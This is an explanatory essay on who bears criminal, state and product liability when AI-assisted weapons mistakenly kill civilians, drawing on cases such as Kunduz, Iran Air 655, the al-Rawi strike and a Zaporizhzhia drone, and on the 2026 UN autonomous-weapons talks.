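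A force can pay compensation without waiting for an investigation to find someone at fault. An official who approves 5,000 attacks with a 1% error rate can expect about 50 claims, and could set the money aside before the attacks begin. If the force considers that too much to pay, it might ask why it was willing to let the farmers bear the loss instead.

The force also has to correct the fault. It could stop using the drones in the valley, retrain the classifier on covered trailers and test the new version there. If officials know about the error and leave the weapon unchanged, they are to blame for later deaths, whether or not anyone was to blame for the first.

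Holding the institution answerable would not fully satisfy Sparrow, who wants particular people to take responsibility for the decision to kill. It can also shield people who were at fault, if a ministry pays the family, announces that "the system failed" and investigates no further. The force can pay the family at once and still investigate what each person knew, including the official who signed the approval.

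## Legal responsibility for a lethal error

A lethal error can lead to a criminal trial, a claim against a state or a lawsuit against a manufacturer, and each route requires different proof. Bo wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled targeting. Lawyers therefore have to reason from older cases about shells, rockets and aircraft.

### Intent to attack civilians

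The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting. Prosecutors must prove the attack and the mental element, meaning what the accused intended and knew. Under the statute's general rule, people intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. An honest mistake is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent. An officer who believes a farm lorry is a military vehicle does not intend to attack a civilian, whether the belief came from binoculars or a classifier.

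Heller uses this point to argue that autonomous weapons do not create a new accountability gap, the legal counterpart of the philosophers' responsibility gap. A soldier who mistakes a vehicle for an enemy tank and attacks it is not a war criminal, and neither is one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. In Heller's view, autonomous weapons are a concern only if they widen the existing gap. Bo agrees that the gap exists but denies that it is inevitable. She attributes it partly to laws aimed at intended harm, partly to a lack of political will and partly to a belief that some mistakes are bound to happen.

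The US attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 illustrates the existing gap in legal responsibility. The crew of a gunship mistook the hospital for a Taliban-held building and killed 42 people. The military gave 16 people administrative punishments but prosecuted nobody, saying that none of them had known they were attacking a hospital.

Courts disagree about whether recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is enough to convict someone of attacking civilians. Bo cites a 2008 ICC decision that required direct intent to attack civilians, and other ICC judges have interpreted the statute's general rule as requiring near certainty about the result. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a broader view in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. Additional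 Protocol I forbids "wilfully" making civilians the object of attack, and the tribunal held that this word covers recklessness but not negligence.

### What a known error rate can prove

Bo, who has written about this crime and autonomous weapons since 2021, expects courts to put more weight on knowledge and risk, and so to ask whether the user could foresee and understand the danger to civilians. A measured error rate is good evidence on that question, but what it proves depends on how high it is.

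In the farm-vehicle case, with its 1% error rate, the operator neither meant to hit a civilian nor knew that the attack would. The official who approved 5,000 attacks could be almost certain that some would hit civilians, and a prosecutor might argue that this meets the "ordinary course of events" test. But the official directed the attacks at military lorries, and courts have not held that statistical certainty is enough to make an attack on civilians intentional. If it were, any army that fired thousands of shells near a town would be intentionally attacking civilians. Where recklessness is enough, the official's guilt would depend on whether the risk was justified, including whether an easy precaution would have reduced it.

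If 85 of every 100 vehicles that a classifier marks are civilian, an officer who knows this and attacks every marked vehicle without checking will normally hit civilians. A court could therefore conclude that he intended to hit them.

The Yugoslav tribunal drew a similar conclusion in its case against Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader whose forces fired Orkan rockets at Zagreb in May 1995 and killed seven people. The unguided rockets scattered bomblets over a wide area and were fired from near the limit of their range. The judges found that the rockets could not hit specific targets in the city and treated their use there as an attack on civilians.

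In 2011 the tribunal convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, partly because shells had landed more than 200 metres from any military target the judges could identify. They took this as a sign that his gunners had aimed at civilian areas. In 2012 the appeals judges held unanimously that the trial judges had no evidence for a 200-metre margin of error, and a majority acquitted him. Prosecutors who relied on a classifier's error rate would likewise have to show that it came from tests in conditions similar to those of the attack.

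Bo cites the legal scholar Paola Gaeta, who finds it unclear whether an attack caused by a system's failure counts as an act of its user or commander. Bo expects more cases about omissions, such as failing to stop an attack, if soldiers mainly supervise the software. The law is also unsettled on when programmers or the officials who reviewed the weapon could be criminally liable.

Opacity makes causation harder to prove. Courts often ask whether the harm was a foreseeable result of what the accused did, and Bo warns that this test may be impossible to apply to some opaque models. That seems too pessimistic for the person who launched the weapon, because the attack would not have happened without the launch. The problem is more serious in a case against a developer.

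For example, a developer might release an untested update that raises the share of attacks that hit civilians from 1% to 3%. At least two-thirds of the wrong attacks after the update would not have been wrong before it, so there is at least a two-thirds chance that the update caused a particular death. This could satisfy a civil court, which generally requires a claim to be more likely than not, but not a criminal court, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Investigators who have the original image can run it through the old version of the model. If the old version classifies the image correctly, they have much better evidence that the update caused the error.

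### Commanders and their subordinates

Commanders can be guilty of a crime they neither ordered nor wanted. Under the ICC statute, prosecutors must prove that forces under a commander's effective control committed a crime because the commander failed to control them properly. They must also prove that the commander knew or should have known about the crime and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it. Bo reports that many people see command responsibility as a way to close the accountability gap, because "should have known" is much easier to prove than intent.

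Command responsibility is hard to apply to a machine's error because it depends on a subordinate having committed a crime. A drone has no intent, so it cannot commit one, and an operator who honestly trusts the drone's label usually doesn't either. A commander can withdraw or retrain a weapon but can't punish it. Alessandra Spadaro states the objection in the title of a 2023 article, *A Weapon is No Subordinate*.

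Command responsibility still applies when people use the software to commit crimes. If operators discover that a classifier labels ambulances as military and deliberately keep approving those labels, a commander who hears about it and does nothing can be responsible for their crimes. Reports of earlier errors are also evidence against the commander herself, because they show what she knew when she ordered the next attack. This gives a badly run headquarters a reason not to ask for such reports, although the "should have known" standard reduces the benefit of staying ignorant.

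### The responsibility of the state

Bo cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how everyone in a military staff can avoid blame for an error. The officer who estimates civilian casualties can blame pressure from the commander, and the commander can blame the estimate or the intelligence. A claim against the state does not require finding any individual guilty.

Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution is fairly simple for armed forces, because a state is responsible for what its soldiers do as soldiers, even if they exceed their orders. A soldier who launches a drone acts for the state, whichever vehicle the software then selects as a target.

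Deciding whether there was a breach is harder, because lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake violates the rule of distinction. The duty to take precautions is a firmer basis for a claim, because it depends on whether the attackers did everything feasible to verify the target, not on what they intended.

In 2004 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission ruled on cluster bombs that Eritrean aircraft had dropped on a school and the surrounding neighbourhood in Mekele. It was not convinced that Eritrea had aimed at civilians, but held the country liable for failing to take all feasible precautions.

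A claimant could use the same reasoning without explaining why a classifier chose a target. It may be enough to show that the force never measured the error rate, ignored earlier errors or did not look at a recent image it already had. A pattern of errors can also serve as evidence. If a force claims that only 1% of its attacks are wrong, investigators could establish what it hit in 100 randomly chosen attacks. If the claim were true, they would find five or more wrong attacks only about 0.3% of the time. Finding that many would be strong evidence against the claim, even if none of the errors could be explained. The sample has to be random because attacks that reach the news are more likely to have gone wrong.

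Victims can seldom bring such a claim themselves. Courts in one country generally refuse to hear claims against another state for what its armed forces did in war, and the International Court of Justice hears only cases between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran sued the United States there over Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the US cruiser Vincennes shot down over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

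### Liability for "war torts"

In *War Torts* (2022), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes that states pay for the civilian harm they cause in armed conflict, whether or not their acts were lawful. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. At present, a state owes nothing under international law for a lawful attack that kills civilians. Her scheme would operate alongside war crimes trials.

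Opacity affects this legal route the least. The family would have to prove which state attacked and what harm followed, but not why the software chose the target or whether an officer was careless. This matters because a family may never be able to isolate one error when errors in equipment, data, communication and use "compound each other" (Crootof, quoted in Bo).

No such scheme exists, and states have little reason to join one. A country defending its cities against an invasion could owe large sums for lawful attacks, while a rich attacker might treat compensation as an ordinary cost of war. It would also be hard to prove whose weapon caused the harm when several forces use similar drones.

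### Claims against the manufacturer

A family could also sue the company that made the system. Product liability law generally covers manufacturing defects, design defects and failures to warn of dangers. A wrong label does not by itself prove a design defect, because every classifier makes errors. In many American courts, the family would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. A test in which better training data reduced the error rate from 3% to 1%, for example, would be good evidence, but the company and the armed force usually hold the data needed to run it.

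A revised European Union directive makes product liability easier to prove for products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product. If technical complexity makes full proof excessively difficult, courts can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. It is unclear how much this would help the family of someone killed in a foreign war, since military secrecy and other legal barriers would remain.

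American law protects military suppliers in two further ways. The first comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 5–4 Supreme Court decision from 1988. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, drowned after his aircraft crashed into the sea, and his father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards against the water. The court held that a supplier is not liable for a design defect under state law if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about but the government did not.

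All of these conditions fit a learned classifier poorly. A contract that requires 95% accuracy does not specify which vehicles the classifier may get wrong. Lower courts have held that a rubber stamp does not count as government approval of a design, and after retraining, the parameters may no longer match the version that officials approved. The duty to warn covers only known dangers, so a developer that never tested its model on farm vehicles might have nothing to report.

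The second protection comes from *Koohi v. United States* (1992). Relatives of some passengers on Iran Air 655 sued the United States and the companies that built Aegis, the air-defence system on the ship that shot the plane down. A federal appeals court in California dismissed both claims. Congress has not allowed lawsuits against the government over combat activities in wartime, and the court held that the same policy protected the manufacturers. This applied whether or not the forces hit the intended target or chose it wisely, and whether their missiles turned out to be "smart" or "dumb".

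This covers almost exactly the case of a classifier that marks a civilian aircraft as hostile. In 2009 a federal appeals court in Washington gave similar protection to contractors that had supplied interrogators and interpreters at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. A foreign civilian therefore has little chance of winning damages in an American court for a battlefield error. The government has better options against a supplier. It can sue for three times its losses under the False Claims Act if a developer knowingly lied about its test results to get paid.

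### Records an investigator would need

Without recordings from the ship's Aegis system, Navy investigators of the Vincennes incident would have had to rely on the crew's memories. The crew reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and sending a military identification code, but the tapes showed that it was climbing and sending a civilian one. The investigators concluded that the system had worked as designed and that people under stress had misread or misreported its data.

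Logs can be just as useful when the software is a learned model. In 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators could tell from the logs, without interpreting the network's parameters, that the software first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and then kept changing its label for her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Bo notes that courts dealing with such cars, like earlier investigators of automated aircraft, have sometimes placed responsibility mainly on the user.

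After a lethal error, an investigator would need at least the following records.

| Record | What an investigator can establish |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and the software that ran it | Whether the same input produces the same output again |
| Input image, signal or database entry | Whether the fault began in the data or in the model |
| Output and score | What the system reported, and with how much confidence |
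| Threshold, and who set it | Whether a stricter setting would have left the target unmarked |
| Reviewer's screen, with times | What the person could have noticed and how long they looked |
| Test record, with conditions | What error rate officials had accepted, and where it applied |

Investigators have to find out what was at the site, and they also need the version of the system used in the attack. A force could keep every version of an image classifier, since a network with ten million parameters takes up only about 40 megabytes. Large language models are harder to preserve, particularly if a supplier runs them on its own computers and later retires them. Because their answers can vary, the force would also have to save the full prompt and the settings that control randomness. A body outside the unit that carried out the attack should hold a copy of these records, because the unit's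 officers may have a reason to lose them.

### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On 2 February 2024 the United States attacked more than 85 targets at seven facilities in Iraq and Syria, after a drone killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that machine-learning algorithms had helped narrow down the targets (The National, *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen*, 2024). Moore said the software helped find potential targets but did not verify them (BNN Bloomberg, *US used AI to help find Middle East targets for airstrikes*, 2024). She said a person checked every step that involved AI and that "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off".

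One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student in Iraq. The US military accepted that it had killed him unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence dated 29 January 2025. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, examined whether AI had caused the error. A Central Command spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described.

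Both statements can be true if nobody recorded whether the software suggested the target, but then "no indication" means very little. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they did not examine the technology used to select targets. A single entry stating whether Maven had nominated the site would have answered the question.

There may also have been no classifier error. The strike hit a parked car, and al-Rawi was standing a few metres away, according to his brother. If the car was a lawful target, his death was incidental, and an investigator should ask whether the planners could have expected someone nearby. An earlier Airwars assessment also found that sources disagreed about whether he was a civilian. Most described him as one, but one listed him among a militia brigade's dead.

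His family said the US military had not paid them. Under Crootof's scheme, they would have a claim whatever role the software had played, but a prosecutor or product liability lawyer would need to know much more about how the target was chosen.

### The drone attack in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, originally a New York Times report, Kramer (2026) describes what Ukrainian experts and officials learned from the wreckage of this drone and others. People had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. By this account, it was then supposed to choose its exact target, probably a propane tank, but it hit a wall on the way and exploded.

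The drones had cameras but no antennas, and each carried a Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer made by Nvidia. The computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted. Officials said they could view the stored terrain images that the drone used to stay on course, and code showing which objects it had learned to recognise and attack.

The missing antennas suggest that nobody was steering the drones by radio, but a drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna. The main evidence that the drone chose its own target is therefore its code, which the public knows only from Ukrainian officials' description. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Ukraine has an obvious interest in its account,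 but the account is detailed, and outside experts could check it if they had access to the hardware.

These investigators appear to have had more technical evidence from an enemy's drone than Central Command could offer about its own strike, but they still lacked most of the records in the table. No published evidence shows the drone's last camera image, its scores or its threshold, and any test results are presumably in Russia. Russia could also encrypt the next version.

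Proving intent might not require those records. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, although it can become a military objective if it supplies an army. If the people who programmed the drone knew that the station served civilians, they chose an unlawful target themselves, and the software only selected which part of it to hit. Prosecutors would have to identify those people and prove what they knew, without having to explain how the model worked.

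### What states agreed in 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Decisions require consensus, so any one of the treaty's 128 parties can block them.

An expert group under the convention spent three years working on possible elements of an international instrument. Its December draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Decision-support software such as Maven would fall outside that description if a person approves each target. The Zaporizhzhia drone would be harder to classify, because people chose the petrol station and the software was to choose the tank.

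The group agreed its final, non-binding text on 5 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text affirms that human control and judgement are necessary to comply with international law and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. It drops earlier references to reliability, predictability, explainability, traceability, design and development. Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text, and does not mention any provision on who would be held responsible for an error. In 2019 the convention's members endorsed the principle that accountability cannot be transferred to machines.

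Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but a Reuters report supports part of its account. *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, published in The Straits Times, states that Washington sought flexibility, including on human judgement, and that both countries prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. The loss of traceability matters most for investigations, because a duty to make outputs traceable could have required forces to keep records like those missing in the al-Rawi case.

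The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating binding rules, but the proposal failed, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. The conference instead gave an expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains that the group can recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol, so a treaty remains possible, though nobody has promised one.

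About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, describes Russia as drawing out the talks and lists Ukraine among the states that supported or would accept a protocol. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

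Supporters of a treaty argue that general rules are not enough when users may not know what a weapon will strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that, before the conference, the UN human rights office also raised concerns about accountability.

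States that consider existing law sufficient point out that it already applies to every weapon. Türkiye said the September text creates no legal standards beyond existing humanitarian law and does not require constant human control, according to a UN transcript. It also opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding instrument. Türkiye is right that an attack on civilians is illegal whatever weapon is used. But existing law is hard to enforce if a force cannot say whether software suggested the target, and a treaty could require the force to record this.

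Supporters could also negotiate a treaty elsewhere, without needing consensus. States did this for the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and Israel have not joined either treaty.
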